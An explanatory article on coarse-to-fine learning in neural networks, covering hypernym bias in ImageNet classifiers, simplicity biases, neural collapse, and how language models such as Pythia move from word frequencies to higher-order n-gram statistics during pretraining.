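# Coarse-to-fine learning in neural networks: simplicity bias and hypernym bias during training

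## What it means to learn coarse categories first

Coarse-to-fine learning is the tendency of neural networks to learn broad distinctions early in training and narrow ones later. Suppose a network is learning to sort photographs into a thousand categories, one of which is tabby cats. After a few passes through the training pictures, it still mislabels many tabbies, often as some breed of dog but seldom as a truck. It reliably tells tabbies from Persian cats only much later.

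Researchers have seen the pattern in the tabby example across whole collections of images. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reported that the early layers of image networks could separate high-level groups of classes quite well after a few rounds of training, while later layers needed many more rounds to separate individual classes. In *Hypernym Bias* (2025), Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin named this tendency after the linguistic term for a broader category.

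A network's earliest mistakes follow coarse categories less closely than its later ones. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein et al., 2026) tracked which classes two image networks mistook for which others during training. Early on, the wrong answers clustered in a few dominant classes. If "truck" were one of them, a network might briefly label a tabby cat as a truck. The order of the training images and the network's random starting point both influenced these early errors. Groups that make sense to a person, such as animals or trees, emerged later.

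### What happens when a classifier trains

A classifier takes an input, here a picture, and returns a probability for each class on its list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. What it computes depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, often millions of them. Training changes the weights so as to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which for a single picture is

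$$L = -\ln p_{\text{correct}}$$

where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Gradient descent works out, for every weight at once, which direction of change would lower the loss, moves each weight a small step that way, and repeats. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the method then goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Researchers who study the order of learning save copies of the network along the way, known as checkpoints, and test each copy separately.

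A neural network has inner layers between its input and its output. The pattern of activity that a picture produces in a layer is the picture's representation in that layer. We can think of this representation as a point in a space with many dimensions, where pictures that the network treats alike lie close together.

The loss depends only on the probability the network gives to the correct class, so it does not favour coarse categories over other groups of the same size. If the network gives "tabby" a probability of 0.1 on a picture of a tabby, the loss is about 2.3, whether the remaining 0.9 is on dogs or on trucks. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1000, about 6.9. Malashin and colleagues count 398 animal classes among the 1,000 in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research. A network that could recognise an animal and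 nothing more would guess evenly among those 398, and its loss on the tabby would drop to about 6.0. The loss would drop by the same amount if the network learned to recognise any random group of 398 classes that included "tabby". The training labels don't mention animals, so the reason networks learn the animal group before a random one must lie in the pictures, the design of the network and the way gradient descent moves.

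Researchers often use WordNet to decide which categories count as broad. WordNet is a database of English that groups synonyms together and links each group to more general and more specific ones. The broader category is called the hypernym and the narrower one the hyponym, so "dog" is a hypernym of "bulldog". ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet. The path up the tree from "tabby" passes through "cat", "carnivore", "mammal" and "animal". Dog breeds join that path at "carnivore", while trucks join it only somewhere above "animal".

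We can measure coarse accuracy without retraining the network. We replace the predicted label and the true label with their ancestors at a chosen level of the class tree, then check whether the two match. Classes that share an ancestor at that level form a superclass. If the network labels a tabby "beagle", the answer is wrong among the thousand classes but right among "animal", "artifact" and "other". Every correct fine answer is also a correct coarse answer, so coarse accuracy is never lower than fine accuracy, and a high coarse score early in training is weak evidence that the network learns coarse categories first. Hypernym bias is the stronger claim that coarse accuracy gets close to its own final value in fewer epochs than fine accuracy does.

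WordNet groups categories by meaning, but the network receives only pixels, so its groupings were not guaranteed to match WordNet's. Malashin and colleagues concede that mapping the relations between categories fully and consistently is arguably impossible, but they need to assume only that members of a broad category tend to share features.

The agreement does not last in the final layers if training goes on long enough. The classifier eventually reaches neural collapse, a state first described by Papyan, Han and Donoho in 2020. All training examples of a class then have nearly the same representation just before the output, and the centres of the classes are all equally far apart. Malashin and colleagues point out that the tree therefore loses its information about how the classes relate, so a tabby ends up as far from a Persian cat as from a truck.

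### Three claims about order

Hypernym bias means that a classifier separates superclasses earlier in training than it separates the classes within them. This definition doesn't specify how complicated the boundary between two superclasses is, or which properties of the images the network uses to draw it.

Another claim is that the function a network computes from inputs to outputs grows more complex during training. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, call this a dynamical simplicity bias. They measure a function's complexity by the number of hidden units, the network's basic computing parts, that it needs. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged, so each one can add a kink to the graph of the network's function. A ReLU network with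 this bias fits a curve with one kink before it fits a curve with two.

Spectral bias, or the frequency principle, is also a claim about functions: networks fit the slowly varying parts of the target function before the rapidly varying ones. "Frequency" here means how fast the right output changes as the input changes, not how fine the detail in an image is, though the two are easily confused. Malashin and colleagues tested an explanation based on image detail, that networks learn coarse categories first because the blurry content of an image is enough to recognise them. They found that accuracy on coarse categories early in training depended on fine image detail no less than accuracy on fine categories did.

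Distributional simplicity bias concerns which statistics of its inputs a network uses first. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) credit Refinetti and colleagues (2023) with establishing that networks trained with SGD first pick up differences between the class averages, then covariances (which pixels tend to brighten together), and only later higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at a time. They describe a similar progression in language models, whose predictions first track how common single tokens (words or pieces of words) are, then pairs of tokens, then triples.

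These three descriptions may not refer to the same fact. Biderman and colleagues warn that spectral bias and distributional simplicity bias, at least, are not straightforward generalisations of each other, since spectral bias concerns the Fourier decomposition of the learned function and distributional simplicity bias concerns the statistical moments of the data. They suggest, only as a possibility, that both arise because networks learn whatever patterns occur disproportionately often in the training data. Nature, or the way people collect data, may favour patterns that low frequencies and low-order statistics describe well.

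A network can learn simple functions before complex ones without learning coarse categories before fine ones. In an invented example, four classes sit at the corners of a rectangle much wider than it is tall, with tabbies at the lower left, beagles at the upper right, trucks at the upper left and vans at the lower right. The simplest useful function separates left from right. A network that learns this function first will confuse tabbies with trucks, which are both on the left, but will separate them from beagles. Later it also uses height and gets all four classes right. It never separates animals from vehicles without also separating all four classes. Averages don't separate animals from vehicles either, because the average animal and the average vehicle both lie at the centre of the rectangle. If networks do learn the coarse categories first on real photographs, it is because animals look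 more like one another than like trucks in ways that a network can pick up early.

The claims also have separate histories. Much of the interest in categories came from simulations of how children's concepts develop, and in 2019 Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published a mathematical theory of such development in neural networks. For the claim about functions, the usual reference is *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), which found that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise noise afterwards.

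### What "simple" can mean

Researchers use "simple" in at least five senses. Arpit and colleagues meant roughly "shared by many examples", which is quite different from "needs few hidden units".

| Sense of "simple" | A plain example |
|---|---|
| Few effective units | A line with one kink is simpler than a zigzag with ten |
| Low frequency | A slow swell is simpler than a fast ripple |
| Low-order statistics | "Ship pictures are bluer on average" is simpler than a rule about which pixels change together |
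| Short description | "AB" written fifty times is simpler than a hundred random letters |
| Shared by many examples | Fur, which many animal classes have, is simpler than the markings of one breed |

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) describe "several inequivalent notions of simplicity" in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, and their survey lists still others, such as how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A function can be simple in one sense and complex in another. The function sin(1000x) takes ten characters to write, so it is very simple by description length. But its frequency is high, and a ReLU network needs about two thousand kinks, one for each crest and trough, to trace it from 0 to 2π.

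Malashin and colleagues use the last sense in the table when they interpret hypernym bias as a form of simplicity bias. Classes under one hypernym share features, so the neurons that detect those features respond more often and, in their account, train faster. This reading of their results is plausible, but it does not imply that the boundary between animals and artifacts is simple in any of the other four senses.

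### Order during training and preference at the end

"Simplicity bias" can also refer either to the order of learning, in which simple functions come early in training, or to a preference, by which the network ends up with a simple function out of the many that would fit the training data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses the term for a tendency, present even before training, to favour simple functions. Consistent with this usage, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) treats spectral bias, which unfolds during training, as a related but different effect. Hypernym bias refers only to the order of learning, since a classifier that can tell tabbies from Persians by the end of training has learned more than the coarse categories.

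A network can favour simple functions without learning them before complex ones. *Neural Redshift* (2024) describes an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues repeatedly drew a network's weights at random and kept only the draws that fit the training data. This procedure involves no gradient descent, and so no sequence of stages, yet the networks it found also did well on test data. The explanation in *Neural Redshift* is that random weights nearly always produce simple functions, and simple functions that fit the training data generalise. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes a related result by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated how likely random sampling is to produce each function, given a perfect fit to the training data. This likelihood correlated well with the probability that SGD would arrive at the same function.

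But the evidence from random sampling is mixed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that randomly drawn networks generalised poorly in another set of experiments. They attribute the conflicting results to differences in training set size. In their own tests on binary networks, the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the training data grew. This suggests that when data is scarce, gradient descent helps networks generalise in a way that random sampling does not.

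A network can learn simple patterns first and still end with a complex function. If some training examples have wrong labels, the network learns the shared patterns first but can go on to memorise the wrong labels too. A network can also reach a simple solution without learning in stages. Zhang and colleagues trained linear networks, whose output is a purely linear function of the input. From small random weights, the loss went through a series of plateaus, where it hardly fell, and the network used more effective units after each one. They then started from large weights that already used almost exactly the required number of effective units. The loss fell in one rapid drop with no plateaus, and the network still reached a solution that needs few units.

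Networks can still strongly prefer simple features at the end of ordinary training. When several features each predicted the label perfectly, the networks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) relied on the simplest one alone. The preference also depends on the amount of data. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, which minimizes the combined length of the rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. With few examples, a short rule gives the smallest total, even if it is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. With more examples, a longer rule can give a smaller total because it leaves less unexplained. This is also a progression from simple to complex, but it occurs across training sets of different sizes,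 and each network in it may have finished training.

A bias present before training also may not survive it. Das and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-9, from starting weights of many sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate (small steps), test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although training accuracy exceeded 99.5% throughout. With Adam, a method that adapts the step for each weight, the spread was only 4.3 percentage points, and a well-tuned SGD recipe eliminated it. They measured accuracy rather than simplicity, so the evidence is indirect. But if the training recipe determines whether the effects of the starting weights persist, the simplicity of untrained networks is a poor guide to what a trained one will compute.

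## Image classifiers watched during training

One way to find out what a classifier learns first is to save it at successive epochs and look at its mistakes. A confusion matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts how often the network gave the column's label to an image of the row's class. When similar classes are listed next to each other, confusions between them form blocks along the diagonal.

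In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues present a program for viewing such grids. They trained AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and compared its confusions after the first, second and last epochs. Before training, the errors were spread evenly over the grid. After one epoch, large blocks had formed, and natural objects were separated from artifacts. In the second epoch, these blocks became cleaner and smaller ones appeared inside them. By the last epoch, most of the remaining confusions were within narrow groups of classes.

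They also examined networks that other researchers had trained. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artifacts. They found these blocks by sorting the rows and columns by similarity, which tends to concentrate errors within blocks, but sorting the classes by WordNet gave the same grouping.

Blocks in the grid after one epoch suggest hypernym bias but don't establish it. With only two or three large groups, a network that guesses at random will put nearly half of its errors in the right group. The grid also doesn't measure how close coarse and fine accuracy are to their final values. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin supplied such a measure in 2025, along with a control for lucky guesses.

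### Scoring one network at two levels

Malashin and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and scored the same predictions at several levels of generality. For the coarser levels, they replaced each predicted and true class with its nearest ancestor on a chosen list of superclasses, using a simplified WordNet in which every category has a single parent. The classifiers never received the superclass labels, so the scoring could not affect their training.

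The top level of this tree has nine categories of very unequal size. Artifacts account for 522 of the ImageNet classes and animals for 398, while people account for 3 and sports for none. Malashin and colleagues kept artifacts and animals as they were and merged the other seven into one superclass of 80 classes.

As a control, they randomly assigned the 1,000 classes to three groups of the same sizes (522, 398 and 80). A random group might contain tabbies, trucks and teapots. Accuracy on these groups shows how much a network gains just from having three answers to choose from instead of a thousand.

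This gain is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the network's accuracy on the 1,000 classes. When it gets the class wrong, it may still land in the right random group by luck, with a probability $q$ that depends only on the group sizes:

$$q = 0.522^2 + 0.398^2 + 0.080^2 \approx 0.44$$

The expected accuracy on the random groups is then

$$A_{\text{random}} = p + (1-p)\,q$$

For a network with 79% accuracy on the classes, the formula gives about 88%. The measured figure for such a network was 87.6%.

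Raw accuracies are hard to compare across levels, because a score of 90% would be poor for three superclasses and superb for a thousand classes. Malashin and colleagues therefore divided the accuracy at each epoch $t$ by the best accuracy that the network reached at the same level, at epoch $T$. They called this the relative accuracy:

$$A_R(t) = \frac{A(t)}{A(T)}$$

Relative accuracy still favours levels where guessing pays, since a score that starts at 44% has less far to climb than one that starts at 0.1%. A variant, the relative gain, subtracts the accuracy of guessing, $B$, from both numbers:

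$$G_R(t) = \frac{A(t) - B}{A(T) - B}$$

If we substitute the formula for random groups into the relative gain, the factor $(1-q)$ cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving the relative gain for the 1,000 fine classes. The curves for the random groups and the fine classes should therefore coincide, and they did in ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Any lead the real superclasses have over the random ones is then also a lead over the fine classes, with the effect of guessing removed.

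### Six epochs against sixty-four

In a 200-epoch training run, ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the real superclasses after 6 epochs and on the random ones after 64. Three other networks also learned the real superclasses first. These were the smaller ResNet-18, the compact convolutional network MobileNet-V3, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and learns how to relate them. The final accuracies below come from Malashin and colleagues. The last column, calculated from those accuracies, gives the share of wrong answers that were in the correct real superclass.

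| Network | 1,000 classes | Real superclasses | Random superclasses | Errors inside the right real superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 97.7% | 87.6% | 89% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83.0% | 88% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% | 88% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% | 89% |

The result does not depend on the choice of three superclasses. Malashin and colleagues repeated the ResNet-50 measurement on animal images only, with between 2 and 18 superclasses. With two superclasses, the network needed 6 epochs for the real groups and 46 for the random ones; with 18, it needed 48 and 114. They also used one level of the WordNet tree without merging anything, which gave 72 superclasses of uneven size. ResNet-50 took 31 epochs for the real groups and 114 for the random ones.

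ResNet-18 also took 31 epochs on those 72 superclasses, but it needed only 88 for the random groups. The gap is wider for ResNet-50 because it took longer to get close to its higher final accuracy on fine distinctions, not because it learned coarse ones faster.

The epoch counts also depend on the training recipe. The ResNets used a cosine schedule, which gradually shrinks the step size to almost nothing over the 200 epochs. Networks often gain some of their fine accuracy only once the steps are small, so a shorter schedule would probably lower the figure of 64. The comparison between real and random groups still holds, because both scores come from the same network at the same point in training.

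Malashin and colleagues overstate how much ResNet-50 reduces error relative to ResNet-18. They report reductions of 61% on the superclasses and 43% on the classes. The superclass error fell from 3.7% to 2.3%, which is a reduction of 38%; the 61% is about how many more errors ResNet-18 makes than ResNet-50. The class error fell from 30.2% to 21.0%, a reduction of 30%. With the corrected figures, the larger network still improved proportionally more on the coarse task. This counts against the view that "animal or artifact" is a simple question that a small network can answer as well as a large one.

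### Where the errors fall

The accuracies don't support reading "6 epochs against 64" as two stages, in which the network learns the broad categories before it begins on the narrow ones.

At the end of training, ResNet-50 got the class wrong for 21% of images and the superclass wrong for 2.3%. About 89% of its errors were therefore within the right superclass, such as labelling a tabby as a beagle. For the random groups, the share of errors within the right group was 41%, close to the 44% expected by chance.

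Now suppose that 89% of the errors had stayed inside the right superclass from the start of training. The 95% mark for the real superclasses lies at an accuracy of 92.8%. The network would pass it when

$$p + (1-p)\times 0.89 = 0.928$$

which gives a class accuracy of about 35%. The 95% mark for the random groups lies at 83.2%, and the network passes it only at a class accuracy of about 70%. The two marks sit at very different points on the same learning curve. A network with a constant error share would therefore also show a wide gap between them, with no stage at all in which it learned only coarse categories.

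The share of errors that fell inside the right superclass changed during training, and we can estimate roughly how from another measurement by Malashin and colleagues. They divided the error at each epoch by the final error, separately for classes and real superclasses. For the first 10 to 20 epochs, this ratio was clearly higher for the superclasses than for the classes. After that, the ratios were similar. When the ratios are equal, the share equals its final value of 89%; when the superclass ratio is higher, the share is lower. The share must therefore have risen from roughly chance to about 89% over those early epochs and then stayed about the same.

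At epoch 6, the share of errors that stayed inside the right superclass was still below 89%, so class accuracy must already have been above 35%. (At a class accuracy of 50%, for instance, the share would have been 86%.) A network that picks the correct class from a thousand for more than a third of images is well into fine learning. Coarse learning runs ahead, but it is still under way when fine learning starts. Malashin and colleagues note that superclass accuracy kept rising slowly until the end of training, and from about epoch 20 the coarse and fine errors shrank roughly in proportion.

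The share seems to stay steady across networks as well as across epochs. The four architectures in the table differ by nine points in class accuracy but by only about one point in the share. *Hierarchy in Vision Models* (Stevens, 2024), a set of notes on the literature, summarises a similar finding by Bertinetto and colleagues, who measured how far apart the predicted and true classes lie in ImageNet's tree when a network is wrong. Networks made fewer mistakes each year from 2012 to 2017, but their wrong predictions were no closer to the true class.

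If networks learn the broad groups unaided within a few epochs, teaching them the groups explicitly should help early in training and hardly at all later. Brust and Denzler tried this in *Integrating domain knowledge* (2018). On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, training with the class hierarchy raised accuracy faster at first, but the advantage had almost vanished halfway through training. On ImageNet, the advantage lasted, and final accuracy was 54.2% with the hierarchy and 49.1% without it. Malashin and colleagues attribute the ImageNet gain to the study's loss function, mean squared error, which they consider a poor choice for classification. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it by rerunning the experiment with cross-entropy.

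### Smaller images, and text

Malashin and colleagues looked for the same order in two other collections. They trained a ResNet-18 to 77% accuracy on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Relative accuracy again rose faster for the real superclasses than for random groups of five, but the lead was smaller than on ImageNet and was clearest on the training images, where the estimates are less noisy. They suggest the lead was smaller because some superclasses are hard to tell apart even in principle (two are called "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2") and because groups of five are small, while on ImageNet the largest groups showed the strongest effect.

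The other test used DBPedia, which contains 630,000 short texts from Wikipedia in 14 classes. Malashin and colleagues grouped these classes into five superclasses. One of them, "eukaryote", includes athletes, artists and office-holders as well as animals and plants. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the 14 classes for three epochs. The final error was 0.67% for the classes, 0.48% for random groups and 0.37% for the real superclasses. The gap between real and random groups appeared within the first few hundred training steps.

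Calculated the same way as before, about 45% of BERT's errors stayed inside the right superclass, against 28% for the random groups. This preference for coarse categories is far weaker than on ImageNet, where the figure was 89%. The result is also weak evidence about the order in which a network learns from scratch, because BERT's pretraining text mentioned athletes and plants many times, and the model may already have distinguished them before fine-tuning began.

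### Distances between classes inside the network

Accuracy depends only on the network's final answer. To see whether the inner layers also follow WordNet, Malashin and colleagues compared two sets of distances between all pairs of classes.

The WordNet distance between two classes is the number of steps on the shortest path between them. To measure distance inside the network, the researchers drew two separate batches of training images for each class. For each representation in one class's first batch, they found the nearest neighbour in the other class's second batch. They then counted how many of these neighbours lay within a given radius, averaged the count over all radii up to a maximum, and subtracted the result from one. Two classes whose representations overlap heavily get a distance near zero.

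Finally, they computed the linear correlation between the two sets of distances. It rose steeply in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the upper layers midway through training, and then declined. Lower layers had lower correlations throughout. At the peak, WordNet distance accounts for a little over a third of the variation in the network's distances, which is substantial for a network that was never given the WordNet tree.

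In the raw representation, images of one class unexpectedly did not move closer together over training relative to images of other classes. Malashin and colleagues therefore measured distances after passing the representations through UMAP, a method that reduces many dimensions to a few (here ten) and is designed to keep neighbours together. UMAP preserves close neighbourhoods better than the long distances between far-off groups, and the comparison with WordNet relies on both. They found similar correlations in the top layers with two simpler definitions of class distance, but all three definitions use the UMAP output, so this check can't reveal a distortion that UMAP introduced.

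The decline after the middle of training fits with neural collapse, which erases the relations between classes. To study it, Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 for 350 epochs without the usual random alterations of the training images, so that it could fit them almost perfectly. They then applied the measures that Papyan, Han and Donoho had introduced in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), once to the classes and once to the superclasses. The measures cover four properties:

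- the images of a class lie close together compared with the distances between classes;
- the class centres are equally far from their common mean and at equal angles to one another;
- the network's output weights for a class point in the same direction as the class centre;
- the network's answer is simply the class with the nearest centre.

Some of these properties appeared for the superclasses early in training, well before they appeared for the classes. Malashin and colleagues present this as a link between the beginning and the end of training. In their account, the network groups images into a few broad clusters, then splits these until each cluster holds one class.

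The superclass centres never became equally spaced. Complete collapse of the classes would rule this out, because the superclasses differ so much in size. The centre of a superclass is the average of its class centres, and if all 1,000 class centres are equally spaced, averaging over more of them gives a point closer to the common mean. In complete collapse, the centre of the 80-class group would lie about 3.5 times as far from that mean as the centre of the 522-class group.

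The collapse was also incomplete in practice, with only moderate convergence on ImageNet by these measures. When Malashin and colleagues plotted the class centres without the scatter of individual images, the broad groups gradually faded but remained visible until the last epoch. They expect a larger network and longer training to complete the collapse.

### Are the early layers responsible?

The lower layers of an image network converge earlier in training than the upper ones. If the lower layers were enough to tell animals from artifacts, the network would learn coarse categories first simply because those layers converge first.

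*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* contains evidence for this account. In AlexNet, the responses of neurons in early layers changed little after the second epoch, while deeper layers kept changing. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues also trained a linear classifier (now called a linear probe) on each layer's features to see which groups the layer could already separate. They reported that early layers separated the high-level groups with performance "close to the output layer". In a summary published the following year, *Understanding the Error Structure as a Key to Regularize Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), they attributed this to straight edges and patterned texture, which networks acquire quickly.

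Malashin and colleagues tested the idea with their own probes on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and rejected it. In the trained ResNet-18, probes after each of the four main stages sorted images into the three superclasses with accuracies of 73.2%, 79.6%, 87.7% and 95.5%, and a probe on the output reached 95.8%. Answering "artifact" every time would score about 52%. Intermediate layers did worse on the superclasses than the top layer at every checkpoint in all their experiments.

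It is hard to say how far these seemingly contradictory findings really conflict. Alsallakh and colleagues gave no figures for their probes. They judged them from a diagram that coloured each group by its recall, the share of the group's images that the probe placed somewhere in the group. They also didn't specify which layers counted as early. AlexNet has only five convolutional layers, whereas ResNet-18 has five by the end of its first stage. Performance "close to the output layer" is also easier to reach in AlexNet, which misclassified 42.6% of the validation images.

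The probes in the newer study may underestimate the early layers. Malashin and colleagues trained most of them on ten images per class, using features averaged over regions of the image. In ResNet-18, they also trained probes alongside the network on all the data. These did significantly better, with the largest gains in the early layers, but the pattern across layers was the same, so the shortage of examples doesn't explain that pattern.

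Both groups found plenty of coarse information in the early layers, but they differ on whether nearly all of it is there. The published numbers are better evidence on this point than a colour scale. The probe at the end of ResNet-18's first stage made six times as many coarse errors as the probe on the output. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that simple datasets need only a network's shallower layers, while harder ones need the whole network. By that standard, sorting ImageNet into animals, artifacts and the rest isn't a simple task, because ResNet-18 gained almost eight points on it between the third stage and the fourth.

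But the probes rule out only the strong version of the idea, in which early layers separate the broad groups by themselves. Early layers might still stabilize first and produce features that later layers can use to separate broad groups more easily than narrow ones. A linear probe wouldn't detect this, because it finds only distinctions that can be made with a weighted sum of the features.

Early layers can be forced to do more of the classification. Alsallakh and colleagues attached extra branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained each branch to sort images into groups, beginning with three broad ones at the first layer. Top-1 error on the validation images fell from 42.6% to 34.3%, which they attributed to the hierarchy. But as Stevens points out, the branches also deliver a training signal directly to the early layers, which otherwise receive only a weak one in a network like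 AlexNet. ResNets have shortcut connections that already solve this problem, so they might gain nothing. The experiment also concerns what early layers can learn when trained directly on these groups, which ordinary training doesn't do.

### Are blurry shapes enough?

Malashin and colleagues also rejected the idea that networks learn coarse categories first because the blurry, low-frequency content of an image is enough to recognise them. They blurred the test images to different degrees and compared an early checkpoint with a late one (epochs 10 and 195 for ResNet-50, epochs 5 and 140 for ViT-B/16). If the early network relied on blurry content, blurring should have hurt it less than it hurt the late network, but it didn't for either classes or superclasses.

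The timing of the ResNet-50 test weakens it. The network had reached 95% of its best superclass accuracy by epoch 6, so most of the coarse learning was over by epoch 10. The test would have missed a brief reliance on low frequencies in the first two or three epochs. The networks had also trained on sharp images, so blurred images could cause errors by being unfamiliar as well as by lacking detail. Training on blurred images from the start would be a cleaner test.

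### Breadth or resemblance

A sceptic can accept all of these measurements and still find hypernym bias unremarkable. Animals look different from artifacts, and things that look different are easier to tell apart. On this view, WordNet matters only because its broad categories happen to group things that look alike.

The comparison with random groups doesn't resolve the sceptic's objection. Tabbies, trucks and teapots share neither a meaning nor an appearance, so we can't use them to determine which of the two speeds up learning. Several details in the evidence favour appearance.

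ResNet-50 took 48 epochs to reach the 95% mark with 18 animal superclasses, which contain 22 classes each on average. It took 31 epochs with the 72 superclasses drawn from all of ImageNet, which average only 14 classes. The random versions of both groupings took 114. The larger animal groups took longer to learn than the 72 groups, although breadth alone would predict the opposite. This may be because the animal groups include "terrier" and "domestic cat", which resemble their neighbours far more than most of the 72 groups are likely to. The result fits the sceptic's prediction, but the comparison isn't clean, because the 72 groups are uneven in size and uneven groups are easier to score well on.

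There are similar hints in individual neurons and classes. In GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet, Alsallakh and colleagues found neurons that responded to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, apparently because the two share a pose. They found no neuron that responded to the WordNet category "devices" as a whole. A few narrow classes, such as "ping-pong ball", look so simple that GoogLeNet's middle layers recognised them better than its output did. In tests by Fröhlich and colleagues, a network confused flatfish with men, which WordNet's hierarchy would not predict.

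The images also seem to influence a network before the labels do. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) describes networks trained on deliberately odd superclasses, one of which combined airplanes and dogs. Early in training, the last layer grouped images by their original classes, which the labels didn't mention. The influence of the superclass labels emerged later. *Let's Agree to Agree* reports that networks of quite different designs learn to classify the images in a dataset in much the same order, which suggests that the order comes mainly from the data rather than the network.

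The sceptic is probably right about the cause, but that doesn't make the finding trivial. Animals are easier to tell from artifacts than from one another, which explains why coarse accuracy ends up higher. This doesn't by itself explain why the share of errors inside the right superclass reaches its final value in the first 10 or 20 epochs of 200, because the network could have improved on easy and hard distinctions at the same relative pace. It also isn't obvious in advance what counts as looking alike for a network. If the only evidence that two classes look alike is that the network confuses them, the explanation is circular.

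One solution is to define resemblance before training starts. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) does this for simple networks, where the similarities among items determine which distinctions the network learns first. Broad categories usually come first, but if the sharpest differences lie at a middle level, such as between dogs and birds, that level has the advantage. Unlike an account based on breadth, an account based on resemblance therefore predicts exceptions to the coarse-to-fine order.

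The matching experiment on photographs would group ImageNet's classes by a measure of visual similarity that doesn't depend on the network, then compare how early the network learns these groups and WordNet groups of the same sizes. Malashin and colleagues suggest something close to this as future work, but they would derive the groups from the network's own representations, which would make the test circular again. They did not release their code, and no independent team seems to have repeated even the original comparison.

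The same doubt applies to studies of language. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports that models which store only individual examples can appear to learn general patterns before particular ones, so this order alone may not be evidence of a bias in the learner.

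## Language models watched during pretraining

Unlike an image classifier, a language model reads text cut into tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the cross-entropy of these predictions, averaged over the text. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on a huge general collection of text. This text has no category labels, so if a model learns to treat beagles as dogs, or "dogs" as plural, it does so because this helps it predict the next token.

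To find when a model gains an ability, researchers run the same test on each of its checkpoints and note when the score rises, so they need models whose checkpoints they can obtain. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (weights). *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia has 154 public checkpoints and trained on 300 billion tokens of English text. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, also have public checkpoints. OLMo 3 trained on about twenty times as much text as Pythia, but its developers have not released checkpoints from the earliest part of training.

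A Pythia run takes 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, so we can compare the timing of results from different studies by converting between steps and tokens. Step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the run. Much of what these studies report about grammar happens around then or earlier.

### Word frequencies, then pairs and triples

The simplest fact about a text is how often each token appears. A unigram model uses only these frequencies, so it makes the same prediction at every position. A bigram model also uses the previous token and can learn that "York" often follows "New". In general, an n-gram model predicts each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it.

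Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), correlated the log-probabilities that language models gave to words with those from n-gram models, for every $n$ from 1 to 5. They did this at successive points in pretraining, for models that differed in architecture, size and training data. Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), summarise the result by saying that models learn lower-order n-grams before higher-order ones.

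Correlations of this kind overlap, because a trigram model also reflects how common each word is. Another approach is to ask when a model's predictions come closest to those of an n-gram model. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_n \,\|\, p) = \sum_w q_n(w)\,\ln\frac{q_n(w)}{p(w)}$$

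where $q_n$ is the n-gram model's distribution over the next token $w$ and $p$ is the language model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly. For unigrams, it reached its minimum at step 256 in the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and at step 128 in the one with a billion, which is about 0.5 and 0.3 billion tokens. After that, the predictions moved away from plain word frequencies. Earlier work by Chang and Bergen had found the same approach and departure, first for unigrams and then for higher orders in turn.

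These dates are approximate. Checkpoints were saved at steps that roughly double each time, so the difference between the two models is a single checkpoint. Wang and colleagues also took their n-gram frequencies from Wikipedia articles rather than from Pythia's training text.

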